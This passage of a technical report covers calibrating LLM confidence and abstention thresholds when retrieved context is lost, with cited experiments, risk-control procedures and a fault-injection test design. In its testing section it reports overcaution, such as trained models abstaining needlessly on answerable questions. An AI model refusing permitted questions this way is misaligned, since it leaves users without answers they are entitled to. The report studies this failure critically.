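| Semantic entropy | The same, plus comparisons by a small classifier (up to 45 pairs for ten samples) | The same guess in every sample |
| Probe | None, but it needs the model's activations and labelled answers | Training data without lost context |
| Change when context is removed | One, or a second set of samples | A wrong document that changes the answer |

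Entropy and ρ are not probabilities, so a team has to convert them using questions with known answers before applying Chow's rule. If all those questions had their context, the conversion may be wrong when context is missing.

### The same questions with and without context

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that vary the context and keep the question fixed. Soudani and colleagues did this with two older models, Llama 2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion parameters, using 3,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. They sampled ten answers per question and calculated seven measures of uncertainty, where lower values mean more confidence. The table shows two of these measures on PopQA, a set of factual questions. The first uses token probabilities, and the second, called EigV, roughly counts the different answers among the samples.

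| Model and measure | No document | Irrelevant document | Right document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, token probability | 1.29 | 1.11 | 0.34 |
| Llama 2, EigV | 4.25 | 2.28 | 1.17 |
| Mistral, token probability | 1.51 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Mistral, EigV | 4.18 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

Read from right to left, these figures show what happens when context is lost. When the right document is removed, every uncertainty measure rises sharply, as it should. When it is replaced with an irrelevant document, Llama's token-based measure still rises by most of that amount, but Mistral's EigV does not change. A score might therefore detect an empty policy section but not one that contains the irrelevant policy on shoes.

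When Mistral is given an irrelevant document, its sampled answers agree almost completely. This may sometimes be because they all say the document doesn't help, rather than because Mistral is confident in a wrong answer, and the averages don't distinguish the two. On PopQA questions where the irrelevant document left the answer unchanged, Mistral's uncertainty stayed about the same, so the fall in uncertainty must have come mainly from questions where the answer changed.

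The researchers also set out five axioms for how uncertainty should respond to a document, assuming the document is correct. The last column gives Llama 2's average EigV on PopQA, first without a document and then with one. For the first four axioms, the document came from an ordinary keyword search.

| Axiom | The model's answer | The document | Uncertainty should | EigV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays the same | Supports it | Fall | 1.95 → 1.17 |
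| 2 | Stays the same | Contradicts it | Rise | 2.45 → 1.34 |
| 3 | Changes | Supports the new answer, contradicts the old | Fall | 4.13 → 1.14 |
| 4 | Changes | Supports the old answer, contradicts the new | Rise | 2.59 → 1.45 |
| 5 | Stays the same | Has nothing to do with it | Stay about the same | 2.27 → 2.22 |

No measure satisfied all five axioms. Adding any document lowered uncertainty, even one that contradicted the answer, so Axioms 2 and 4 failed almost everywhere. Axiom 5 held in this case but failed for EigV on the other two benchmarks.

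The proposed remedy multiplies the uncertainty by a factor that depends mostly on whether a separate checking model finds that the document supports the answer. With the fitted weights, if the answer is the same with and without the document, the factor is 0.2 when the document fully supports it and 1.15 when the document doesn't support it at all. On PopQA, this raised the AUROC of EigV from 0.62 to 0.72. The correction requires generating one more answer, without the document, and running the checker. It should help with the shoe policy, but it would make the system more confident about last year's returns policy, because that document does support the answer.

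van Buuren tested partial losses. The experiment used 400 questions from SQuAD, the reading-comprehension test, and gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, all of a passage, none of it, or its first 10%, 30% or 50%. The model answered each question ten times at each level. On 148 questions where the passage made a large difference, accuracy without it was 5%, but the most common answer still made up 52% of the samples.

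That is overconfidence of 47 points. It is less alarming for the shop, because average agreement of 52% is far below a 90% threshold and the shop would withhold most such answers. However, van Buuren chose these 148 questions partly because the model's answers varied without the passage, so the sample excludes cases where the model repeated one wrong answer.

Those cases matter more for a threshold. On 41 of the 400 questions, the model was always right with the full passage and gave essentially the same wrong answer every time without it. For example, without a passage about American football, it said "AFC" stands for "Asian Football Confederation". On another 54 questions, it was right every time in both conditions. Agreement without the passage is about 100% in both groups, but only 54 of the 95 answers (57%) are right. Under the shop's scoring, giving these answers would lose an average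 of about 3.3 points per question. The answer "30 days" could easily belong to the first group.

van Buuren recommends entropy over agreement, and it does contain more information. If five of ten samples say "30 days", agreement is 50% whether the other five agree on 14 days or are all different, while the entropy is 0.69 in the first case and 1.50 in the second. With half the passage present, entropy explained 24% of the variation in accuracy across questions and agreement explained 19%. But entropy is 0 for all 95 of the questions with unvarying answers, so it can't separate the 41 wrong ones from the 54 right ones either.

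This direct evidence is limited. All three models are far weaker than the best current ones, the questions were short and factual, and neither experiment gave the model a plausible result for a different question. Neither experiment measured stated confidence or P(True), which are among the easiest scores for an application to obtain.

### Extra passages and missing options

Most evidence on stated confidence comes from tests that varied something other than whether the right context was present. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Averaged over four benchmarks, each model's ECE was above 0.4, and AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.68. In a controlled test on two of the models, they kept the right passage and added two others. Average confidence rose when the added passages were useless and stayed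 about the same when they contradicted the right one. Because the right passage was always present, this test shows the effect of noise rather than the effect of losing context.

Still, it fits the results for irrelevant documents above. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) similarly found that models stated higher confidence, on average, in identical pieces of partial reasoning when the context contained additional material. If more text tends to raise confidence whatever it contains, replacing the returns policy with the shoe policy could be more dangerous than leaving the section empty.

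P(True) did no better in the tests by Liu and colleagues. With passages from one search method, it ranked answers worse than stated confidence did for three of the four models. Its AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.44, below chance.

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) took 500 multiple-choice medical questions and replaced the correct option in each with "insufficient information."

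| Model | Stated confidence, original questions | Stated confidence, right option removed | Chose "insufficient information" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.86 | 38% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.91 | 0.97 | 16% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.99 | 1.00 | 24% |

GPT-5's confidence fell furthest, although it abstained half as often as GPT-4o. A low confidence score can therefore be a warning sign even when the model chooses to answer. GPT-5 answered 81% of the altered questions wrongly, but its confidence was above 0.8 in fewer than a quarter of those wrong answers. Withholding answers with confidence of 0.8 or lower would have stopped the rest, but probably also many right answers to the original questions, on which GPT-5's average confidence was only 0.81.

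Different confidence scores can also conflict for the same answers. On the altered questions, Llama 3's stated confidence averaged 0.97, while the probability of the option it chose averaged 0.28, close to the 0.25 expected from a random pick among four.

The researchers also added warnings to the original questions, for instance that some clinical details might be incomplete, and counted the models' steady confidence as a failure. That seems too harsh, because the warnings removed no information from the questions. GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 82% and 84%, so a calibrated confidence score should not have changed.

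### General calibration, and what has changed since 2022

P(True) comes from a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Research at the time suggested that larger models judge their own knowledge better, which made asking the model look like an easy solution. Tahermazandarani and colleagues note that later studies found more complicated results.

Part of the reason is how developers now train models. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on human feedback often skews token probabilities, and that training that rewards only right answers worsens calibration. In the original study of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, every model stated more confidence than its accuracy justified. Access to token probabilities has also changed. Tahermazandarani and colleagues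 could not calculate a token-based score for GPT-5 because its interface did not provide them.

A model's stated confidence can reveal little about whether its answers are correct. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, August 2026) audited Apple's on-device model, which has about 3 billion parameters and is available to app developers. On factual questions, the model's average stated confidence was 98.8 out of 100, with an ECE of 70.1 points. Its AUROC was 0.471, so its confidence separated correct from incorrect answers slightly worse than chance. Subtracting 70 from every score would remove most of the ECE but leave the AUROC unchanged, so it would not produce a useful threshold for deciding when to abstain.

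Agreement among five sampled answers separated right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.749 versus 0.529 on trivia and 0.789 versus 0.519 on arithmetic problems. The audit removed no context, so it doesn't measure how either score changes when context is lost. But stated confidence stayed near 99 when most answers were wrong, so it is unlikely to fall much when a document disappears.

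Stated confidence can be useful. GPT-5's was well calibrated on the original medical questions, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.04. But those questions were complete, so the result doesn't show how its confidence would change if a patient's record failed to load.

### Confidence over a conversation

An agent may lose context partway through a conversation that keeps getting longer, when a tool returns nothing useful. Zhang and colleagues tested a close equivalent with guessing games where each turn gave four open models another clue to a hidden object or city. They then replaced a real clue with an empty exchange, such as "Is this a valid hint?" and "Yes."

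Confidence should not rise after an exchange that provides only a useless clue. In the city game, P(True) rose from 52% to 67% for Qwen2.5 72B and from 74% to 85% for Llama 3.1 8B, with no significant change for the other two models. P(Sufficient) fell from 14% to 3% for Llama 3.1 70B, which is reasonable. That model's P(Sufficient) was also well calibrated in the city game, with an InfoECE of 0.05, compared with 0.80 for its P(True). But for Qwen2.5 72B in the object game, the InfoECE of P(Sufficient) was 0.46, slightly worse than that of P(True).

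Replacing the full exchange of clues with a short summary of the same clues barely changed accuracy, but it could shift the models' confidence scores. In the object game, Qwen2.5 7B's P(Sufficient) fell from 63% to 13%. Stated confidence sometimes rose instead, as it did from 81% to 88% for Llama 3.1 70B in the city game. If an agent replaces its history with a summary, a threshold chosen on full conversations could therefore cause false abstentions when applied to P(Sufficient) and let through more errors when applied to stated confidence, even if the summary has lost no information.

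These games averaged only seven or eight turns, so they are weak evidence about conversations long enough to need a summary. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) proposes measuring ECE separately at each turn, which would show whether calibration drifts. A team should do this for every confidence score it uses, because one score can't substitute for another. In *Not One Belief*, after one kind of follow-up message, the probability Qwen2.5 7B assigned to its answer rose in 172 of 200 conversations while its stated confidence did not. In 51 of those, its stated confidence fell.

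## Setting the threshold on data, or training the model to abstain

Chow's rule needs a calibrated probability, but many confidence scores are not calibrated. A team can instead choose the threshold from data by collecting answers, having people mark them right or wrong, and looking for a score above which few enough are wrong. Alternatively, it can train the model to abstain without an external threshold.

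### The risk–coverage curve

Suppose a team sorts ten graded answers from highest to lowest confidence score, and the fourth, eighth and tenth are wrong. Lowering the threshold one answer at a time gives these results.

| Answers given | Newest answer | Wrong so far | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | Right | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | Right | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | Wrong | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | Right | 1 | 20% |
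| 6 | Right | 1 | 16.7% |
| 7 | Right | 1 | 14.3% |
| 8 | Wrong | 2 | 25% |
| 9 | Right | 2 | 22.2% |
| 10 | Wrong | 3 | 30% |

Plotting the last column against coverage, from 10% to 100%, gives the risk–coverage curve. The area under this curve (AURC) is the average of the ten risks, here 0.153. If the three wrong answers were ranked last, it would be 0.065, and a random ranking would average 0.30.

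Franc and colleagues interpret the area under the curve as the expected risk if coverage were picked at random. Operators don't choose coverage that way, so the part of the curve near the intended coverage matters more than the total area. The area also depends on both how often the model is right and how well the score ranks its answers. If a second model made only one error in ten, ranked fourth, its area would be 0.110, better than the first model's. But its AUROC would be 0.33, worse than chance, compared with 0.76 for the first.

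### A threshold with a guarantee

Based on the table, a system with a risk limit of 20% would answer the top seven questions, where the risk is 14.3%. But one error in seven answers is very little evidence. At 95% confidence, the true error rate could be as high as 52%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave a procedure that allows for this kind of luck. The team first chooses a risk limit r* and a small probability δ, such as 5%, that it will accept of the guarantee being false. It then follows these steps:

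1. Set aside m questions that the model did not train on, have the system answer them, and mark the answers. The questions must be independent draws from the same mix that the system will receive in use.
2. Sort the answers by confidence and put the threshold at the middle one.
3. Count the n answers at or above the threshold and the k wrong ones among them.
4. Calculate an upper bound b on the true error rate by solving Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ′, where j runs from 0 to k and δ′ is δ divided by log₂ m, rounded up.
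5. If b is below r*, lower the threshold to the middle of the remaining range. Otherwise raise it. Repeat from step 3 until the search has tried log₂ m thresholds, rounded up.
6. Use the lowest threshold whose bound was below r*. If there was none, the data do not support answering under that limit.

The equation in step 4 gives the error rate at which k or fewer errors in n answers would have only a small probability, δ′. This rate is called a Clopper–Pearson bound.

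The division by log₂ m corrects for testing several thresholds on the same data. With 1,000 questions, the search tries ten thresholds. If each bound had a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one was too low could approach 50%. Giving each bound a 0.5% chance keeps that overall chance below 5%.

Even if the assistant makes no errors in the sample, the bound b stays above zero, because the equation reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ′. For a single look at 95% confidence, 300 answers without an error give b = 0.99%, so the true error rate could still be about 1%. With the correction for ten looks, it could be nearly 1.8%. An assistant that is right 95% of the time would be expected to get 50 of 1,000 answers wrong. A single look at that result gives a bound of 6.3%, so the team could not certify a limit of 6%, even though the assistant's true error rate is 5%.

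Later work wastes less data on the correction. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) includes a version that chooses the threshold on one set of questions and checks it once on another. This needs no correction but splits the data. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) instead tests thresholds in a fixed order. *COIN* (2025) drops the correction on the grounds that risk typically rises as the threshold loosens, which holds for a good score but may not hold for one that ranks answers badly.

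Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their procedure on image classifiers, with δ set at 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the classifier was right on 93.5% of images. They used about 5,000 images to choose thresholds and another 5,000 to test them. With the error limit set at 1%, the classifier answered 78.6% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. At 5%, it answered 96.0% and was wrong on 4.86%. The risk stayed below the bound at all six limits they tried.

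### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) offers a different guarantee, with a simpler calculation. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method makes it unlikely that a team ends up with a bad threshold. Conformal risk control limits only the expected loss on the next question, averaged over all the sets of held-out questions the team might have drawn. A team with an unlucky draw can therefore get a threshold whose expected loss is above the limit, as long as lower losses from other possible draws keep the average within it.

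The method requires a loss that never increases when the system becomes more cautious. The share of answers that are wrong does not qualify. In the ten-item example, tightening the threshold from seven answers to four raises that share from 14.3% to 25%. A loss of 1 for each wrong answer given, and 0 for a right answer or an abstention, does qualify, because extra caution can only turn a 1 into a 0. If B is the largest possible loss and α the limit, the procedure picks the least cautious threshold that satisfies

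(total loss on n held-out questions + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Adding B amounts to assuming that the next answer will be wrong. With 1,000 held-out questions and a limit of 5%, the threshold may let through at most 49 wrong answers.

This limits wrong answers as a share of all questions. If the system answers only half the questions, a 5% limit allows up to 10% of its answers to be wrong. The shop's own scoring doesn't qualify as a loss either, because withholding a right answer gives up a point, so extra caution can increase the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the procedure can miss its limit by almost any amount with losses of this kind. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to them when the chosen threshold is stable, meaning that one more data point changes it little.

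The proof also assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the held-out questions and the next question is equally likely. The next question is then equally likely to be any of the n + 1 questions, so its expected loss is their average loss. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) calls this assumption a limitation because real data may violate it.

Authors don't use the method's name consistently. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a procedure that applies the Clopper–Pearson bound and gives a guarantee like Geifman and El-Yaniv's. A team using a software package should check which of the two guarantees the package provides.

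### When the loss rate changes

Both guarantees fail if the system starts losing context more often, because the new questions no longer come from the same mix as the held-out ones.

Suppose the running example's assistant loses its context on 1% of questions in a good month, and its confidence score doesn't respond to the loss. The team marks 8,000 answers and finds 444 wrong, or 5.55%. It makes a single check of the policy of answering everything, and the 95% bound is 5.99%, just inside a limit of 6%. Then the search service begins to fail on 10% of questions. The error rate becomes

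0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 60% = 10.5%.

The team made no mistake in its calculation, and its certificate still gives an error limit of 6%. But each extra percentage point of lost context adds 0.55 points to this assistant's error, so the error exceeds the limit once the loss rate passes about 1.8%.

A score calibrated separately with and without context would prevent this. Every answer above a threshold of 0.94 would have at least a 94% chance of being right, whether or not its context arrived, so the risk could not exceed 6% at any loss rate, but an outage would lower coverage.

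Salem and colleagues measured a similar failure in three small open models answering multiple-choice questions. They set one threshold for all questions, with a risk limit of 10%, and then changed the proportions of the question groups. The risk exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. The groups differed in subject and difficulty, and no context was missing, but the same arithmetic applies when the proportion of questions with missing context changes.

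### Four remedies for a changing loss rate

If the pipeline or a detector can flag some of the questions that lost context, the team can set a separate threshold for the flagged questions. In the running example, the assistant should abstain on all of them. The table shows the risk with the earlier detector, which catches 80% of losses and wrongly flags 10% of intact questions.

| Questions that lose context | Risk, no loss noticed | Risk, with the detector | Risk, every loss recognised |
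|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.55% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| 5% | 7.75% | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 16.0% | 7.9% | 5.0% |

With the detector, the 6% limit fails at a loss rate of 7.7% instead of 1.8%. Salem and colleagues' version of this remedy gives each group its own threshold and divides δ among the groups so that all the guarantees hold at the same time. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, it eliminated the violations for the two more accurate models in 500 trials but reduced coverage by 22 to 37 percentage points. On the harder MMLU-Pro, one of those models abstained on every question and the other still slightly exceeded the limit.

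Each group also needs enough marked answers. Salem and colleagues require at least 30, and showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10% takes 29 answers with no errors. If 1% of questions lose their context, a team that marks 1,000 ordinary questions will have only about ten such cases, so it will have to create more by removing context on purpose.

A second remedy is to monitor the loss rate itself. Suppose the team reads 200 logged prompts a day and raises an alarm if six or more are missing their context. At a loss rate of 1%, this would cause a false alarm on fewer than 2 days in 100. At 10%, it would almost certainly catch the outage on the first day. But if the rate rose only to 3%, enough to push the error rate to 6.65%, the alarm would fail to go off on nearly half of days. Code that counts empty results can check every prompt and is much faster, but it misses losses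 that look like normal content. After an alarm, the team can switch the pipeline to fail-closed while it finds the fault.

Recalibration, the third remedy, repeats the whole procedure on new data. Salem and colleagues found that it restored the guarantee after the prompt changed. It suits lasting changes, such as a new prompt or search engine. An outage will usually end before anyone has marked the several hundred answers needed, and the new threshold would then be wrong for normal operation.

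The fourth remedy is to calibrate on a mixture that deliberately includes examples with lost context. If the team sets its threshold on data with a 10% loss rate, and answers without context are riskier, the risk limit also holds at any lower loss rate. In the running example, the score doesn't respond to the loss, so no threshold brings the risk from 10.5% down to 6%, and the assistant would have to abstain on everything. This remedy is therefore useful only if the mixture also improves the score.

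### Learning a better score from a mixture

The idea of fitting a score on mixed data comes from Kamath, Jia and Liang's *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020). They trained a version of BERT to find answers in Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD benchmark, then tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD and another set of questions, such as trivia or questions about news articles.

The model's probabilities were an unreliable guide to its accuracy in this mixture. When it gave its answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the unfamiliar questions. A single threshold therefore withheld too many answers on SQuAD and too few on the unfamiliar questions.

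Kamath and colleagues trained a small separate model, called a calibrator, to predict whether each answer was right. It used seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. Half of its training examples came from SQuAD and half from a third set of questions that was different from both sets in the test. The table shows how many questions each method could answer while keeping 80% of its answers right, averaged over 20 combinations of data.

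| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own probability | 48.2% |
| Own probability, with the third set added to the model's training | 51.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% |
| Calibrator trained on the mixture | 56.1% |
| Perfect ranking of the same answers | 74.9% |

The mixture helped even though the calibrator never trained on the kind of unfamiliar question used in the test. It helped most when the third set resembled the test questions, for example when both used snippets from web pages. Someone applying the method to lost context should therefore include several kinds of loss in the mixture, not only empty passages.

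The calibrator had almost no advantage when the test questions were all from SQuAD or all unfamiliar. It helped when the two were mixed, and a pipeline that loses context on some questions produces this kind of mixture. Passage length was one of the most useful features, and coverage fell to 51.7% without it. A calibrator that sees passage length could easily learn that an empty passage makes a wrong answer more likely.

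The same paper gives reason for caution about this result, because every question in its main tests had its answer in the passage. When Kamath and colleagues used the scores to pick out questions that their passages could not answer, the calibrator reached 54.0% on the benchmark's measure, against 48.9% for always making the most common choice. They conclude that recognising unanswerable questions is a very different task from knowing when unfamiliar data will cause errors. Noticing that a question's policy never arrived is closer to recognising an unanswerable question.

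### Training the model to abstain

Instead of setting an external threshold, developers can train the model itself to choose whether to answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. By Chow's rule, a model that maximised this reward would answer whenever it had more than a 50% chance of being right.

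The zero reward for abstaining matters because the training method compares responses to the same question. If everything except a right answer earned −1, an abstention and an invented answer would score the same, and the model would learn nothing from comparing them. With TruthRL's rewards, the abstention scores higher, so training makes it more likely. If a third response is right, it scores highest, and training makes abstention less likely on that question.

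The next table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved passages. The last two columns use this report's scoring, with a penalty of 1 or 9 for each wrong answer.

| Version of the model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Points, L = 1 | Points, L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | +0.05 | −3.43 |
| Trained with +1 for right, −1 otherwise | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | +0.21 | −2.95 |
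| TruthRL, reward of −0.5 for abstaining | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | +0.31 | −1.84 |
| TruthRL, reward of 0 for abstaining | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | +0.37 | −1.18 |
| TruthRL, reward of +0.5 for abstaining | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | +0.35 | −0.92 |

Wei and colleagues recommend a reward of 0 for abstaining, which is best when the penalty for an error equals the gain from a right answer. At the shop's penalty of 9, a reward of +0.5 is better, though all five versions would score higher by always abstaining. In the table, training for accuracy alone removes abstention almost completely.

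Without retrieved passages, TruthRL reduced the same model's rate of wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5%, averaged over four sets of questions, and left its rate of right answers almost unchanged. This shows that a model can learn to abstain more when it has only parametric memory. But every question in that test lacked passages, and the prompt did not indicate that any had been supplied.

A model can also be trained to abstain when evidence is missing. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2026) divides the work between a searcher that collects passages and a generator that answers from them. The generator earns a reward for answering correctly when the passages are sufficient and for abstaining when they are not. The searcher earns a reward only when its passages are sufficient and the generator answers.

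Abstaining on poor passages is easier to learn than answering from difficult ones, so the generator tends to become too cautious. Park and colleagues counter this by adding irrelevant passages to sufficient ones and still rewarding only a right answer. Their method is the closest of these to training for lost context, but their main results don't measure abstention, because they switched it off for the tests. With Qwen2.5 7B, an average of 42.3% of answers were right, compared with 40.3% for the best competing method. They also report that the model is much less accurate on questions where it would have abstained, so its abstentions could trigger another search.

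### Trained abstention against an external threshold

Comparing a model trained to abstain with an external threshold is difficult because they usually answer different numbers of questions. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second gives far more right answers but also far more wrong ones. We can't tell from these figures which model is better at choosing what to withhold, because the second might also get 99% right on the 5% of questions where it is most confident.

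In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (October 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues solve this by comparing risk at matched coverage. They find the share of questions that the trained model answers, set the other system's external threshold so that it answers the same share, and compare the error rates.

They also split the difference in risk into two parts. Let r₀ be the original model's error rate when it answers everything, and c the coverage. Then

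risk at coverage c = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis.

G_ans is the net number of wrong answers that the method turned into right ones, divided by the number of answers given. G_dis is the rejection precision, the share of withheld questions that the original model would have answered wrongly. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and an external threshold withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong. That leaves 16 errors in 70 answers, a risk of 22.9%. A trained model that withholds equally well but also corrects a net four answers has 12 errors, a risk of 17.1%. This lower risk could be mistaken for better abstention, but it comes entirely from the corrected answers.

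This is roughly what Zhang and colleagues found for TruthRL. They tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. Rejection precision averaged 59.47% with a threshold on token probability, 74.84% with P(True), and 84.64% with semantic entropy, about the same as TruthRL's 84.29%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, a net gain of 5.07% of the answers given.

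Their own method, TAPS ("Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select"), follows from this result. It trains the model only to answer correctly, then applies an external threshold. The next table gives the average risk at matched coverage when the score comes from a probe of the model's activations. R-Tuning trains a model to state whether it is sure, and UCPO uses reinforcement learning and adjusts the reward for abstaining during training.

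| Trained method | Its own risk | Threshold on the original model | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, reward of 0 for abstaining | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TAPS had 1.5 percentage points less risk than TruthRL, averaged over three versions of TruthRL, 8.1 points less than R-Tuning, and 9.4 points less than UCPO. It won 17 of 27 comparisons with TruthRL. Its narrow lead over TruthRL came from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, where it was about 5 points better. On the other two models it was slightly worse on average.

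The stronger argument for an external threshold is that a team can adjust it without retraining the model. Qwen3-8B trained with TruthRL answered 78% of TriviaQA questions and got 15.4% of those wrong. A version trained for accuracy, with a threshold on semantic entropy, got 15.7% wrong when it answered the same share of questions. Tightening the threshold until the model answered 46% cut the share of wrong answers to 2.1%. At the shop's penalty of 9, this raises the model's score from −0.44 to +0.36 points per question.

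Changing the reward gave Zhang and colleagues much less control over coverage. When they trained TruthRL with rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 for abstaining, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings. In another test, raising the reward from −1 to −0.9 made coverage drop sharply, and further increases had little effect. The rescaling that He and colleagues identified would explain the sudden drop. In a group with no right answer, it gives a small reward gap between abstaining and being wrong the same effect as a large one. Changing the reward had a larger effect for Wei and colleagues, whose coverage on CRAG ranged from 85% to 66%.

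A threshold added to a model that already abstains can withhold more answers, but it can't recover an answer the model never gave.

TAPS also has drawbacks. Accuracy training often weakened the model's confidence signals, most of all in Llama 3.1 8B, so a team has to refit the probe after each round of training. Semantic entropy needs no fitting, but here it required ten extra answers per question.

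### What changes when context is lost

All of the TAPS results come from closed-book questions, which the models answered from parametric memory, so they don't show what happens when supporting context disappears. Zhang and colleagues leave retrieval and agents to future work. TruthRL's tests included retrieved passages, but none of the tests removed a passage that the prompt claimed to supply.

The near tie in rejection precision therefore may not hold for lost context. A probe fitted on answers with intact context might keep giving high scores after the policy disappears, while a model trained on missing passages could learn to detect the gap, as models trained on blank and wrong images did. The probe could also do better than the trained model. A model that learns to abstain on obscure questions may still answer "30 days" to a common one, and a probe fitted on a mix of intact and lost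 context might catch that answer.

A fair test would give both methods the same training questions, some with their passages removed, and compare their risk at matched coverage, separately for questions with and without their passages. Until someone runs that test, an external threshold is the safer choice for the shop, because its engineers can raise the threshold within minutes of discovering an outage. If a trained model answers too readily without its context, they would have to retrain it or block its answers with other software.

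## Testing a system by removing its context on purpose

Whether a system answers without its context depends on its search code, its prompt, the checks around the model and its threshold, so a team has to test the finished system. Live traffic is a poor test because context losses are rare and unlabeled in the logs. The team can instead remove context on purpose and record the system's responses to the user.

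### Five versions of each question

Like Setiawan's GRAB-RAG, the test keeps each question fixed and varies the evidence. For the shop's laptop question, the versions could be as follows.

| Version | What reaches the model | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | The full returns policy | 14 days |
| Empty | A heading that announces the policy, with no text below it | The policy is unavailable |
| Truncated | The general rule of 30 days, without the exception for opened electronics | The policy is incomplete |
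| Irrelevant | The policy on returning shoes | No policy on laptops was found |
| Misleading | Last year's policy, which allowed 21 days for opened electronics | The current policy is unavailable |

A model can recognise the empty and irrelevant versions by reading its input, but it can't recognise the truncated and misleading ones this way because both support an answer. A poor score on those two is therefore a reason to repair the pipeline rather than the model.

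The team should introduce each fault as early in the pipeline as possible. For example, making the search service time out also tests the fail-closed check, while deleting text from the finished prompt skips it. The team can check the logged prompt to see whether each fault reached the model, because some faults in the tool experiments by Kaynar and colleagues had no effect.

The test should mix questions the model can answer from memory, such as what "refurbished" means, with questions it can't, such as last month's returns from Ireland. The team can sort them by asking each question several times without any context. Both kinds are needed because a system that guesses would look good on public facts alone, while a test of only private facts wouldn't penalize a system for refusing to answer questions it could answer from memory, such as where Dante was born.

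A model can sometimes guess the right answer without the supporting context. Thakur and colleagues asked models about new Minecraft features without retrieval. GPT-OSS 120B got 19.8% of these questions right, although its published knowledge cut-off is earlier than every page the questions came from. It probably inferred the answers from the game's general rules. Unusual values make such guesses easier to spot. If a test copy of the policy allows 17 days, an answer of "17 days" almost certainly came from the policy, and "30 days" did not.

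### Why each version needs its own score

Abstaining is the best reply in four of the five versions, at least for questions the system can't answer from memory, so a system that refuses everything would score 80% on a simple average. A system that correctly answers 95% of the intact questions and abstains on 75% of the others would score 79%.

Existing models show the same problem in milder forms. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, which its developers had trained to abstain. It abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. In *LIT-RAGBench*, Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on every question whose sources contradicted each other, but had the highest rate of needless abstention, 25.9%.

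If a team scores each version separately, it can weight the scores by how often each version occurs in use. Under the running example's scoring, a system that always refuses earns 0 points per question. A new system should have to score higher than both 0 and the system it would replace, and keep false abstentions below a fixed limit.

### The table of outcomes

Each reply then goes into one of seven groups. The points are those of the running example.

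| Outcome | What happened | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Right and grounded | The answer is right and the context supports it | +1 |
| Right from memory | The answer is right, the context doesn't support it, and the reply says so | +1 |
| Wrong but grounded | The answer repeats an error or omission in the context | −9 |
| Fabricated | The reply states as fact a value that the context doesn't support | −9 if wrong |
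| Abstained with the true reason | The context was inadequate, and the reply says what was missing | 0 |
| Abstained with a false reason | The context was inadequate, but the reply blames something else | 0, counted as a fault |
| False abstention | The context was adequate and the model would have answered correctly | 0 instead of +1 |

A fabricated value that happens to be right should earn its point but still count as a fabrication, so that the score measures how many answers are right and the fabrication rate measures how many are made up.

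Some replies both abstain and answer. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) records the two separately. When the researchers steered Qwen 3.5 towards abstaining, 88% of its replies contained an abstention, but 60% also attempted an answer. A reply such as "The policy is unavailable, but you have 30 days" should count as a fabrication, because it gives the customer an unsupported number.

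### Three measures, three winners

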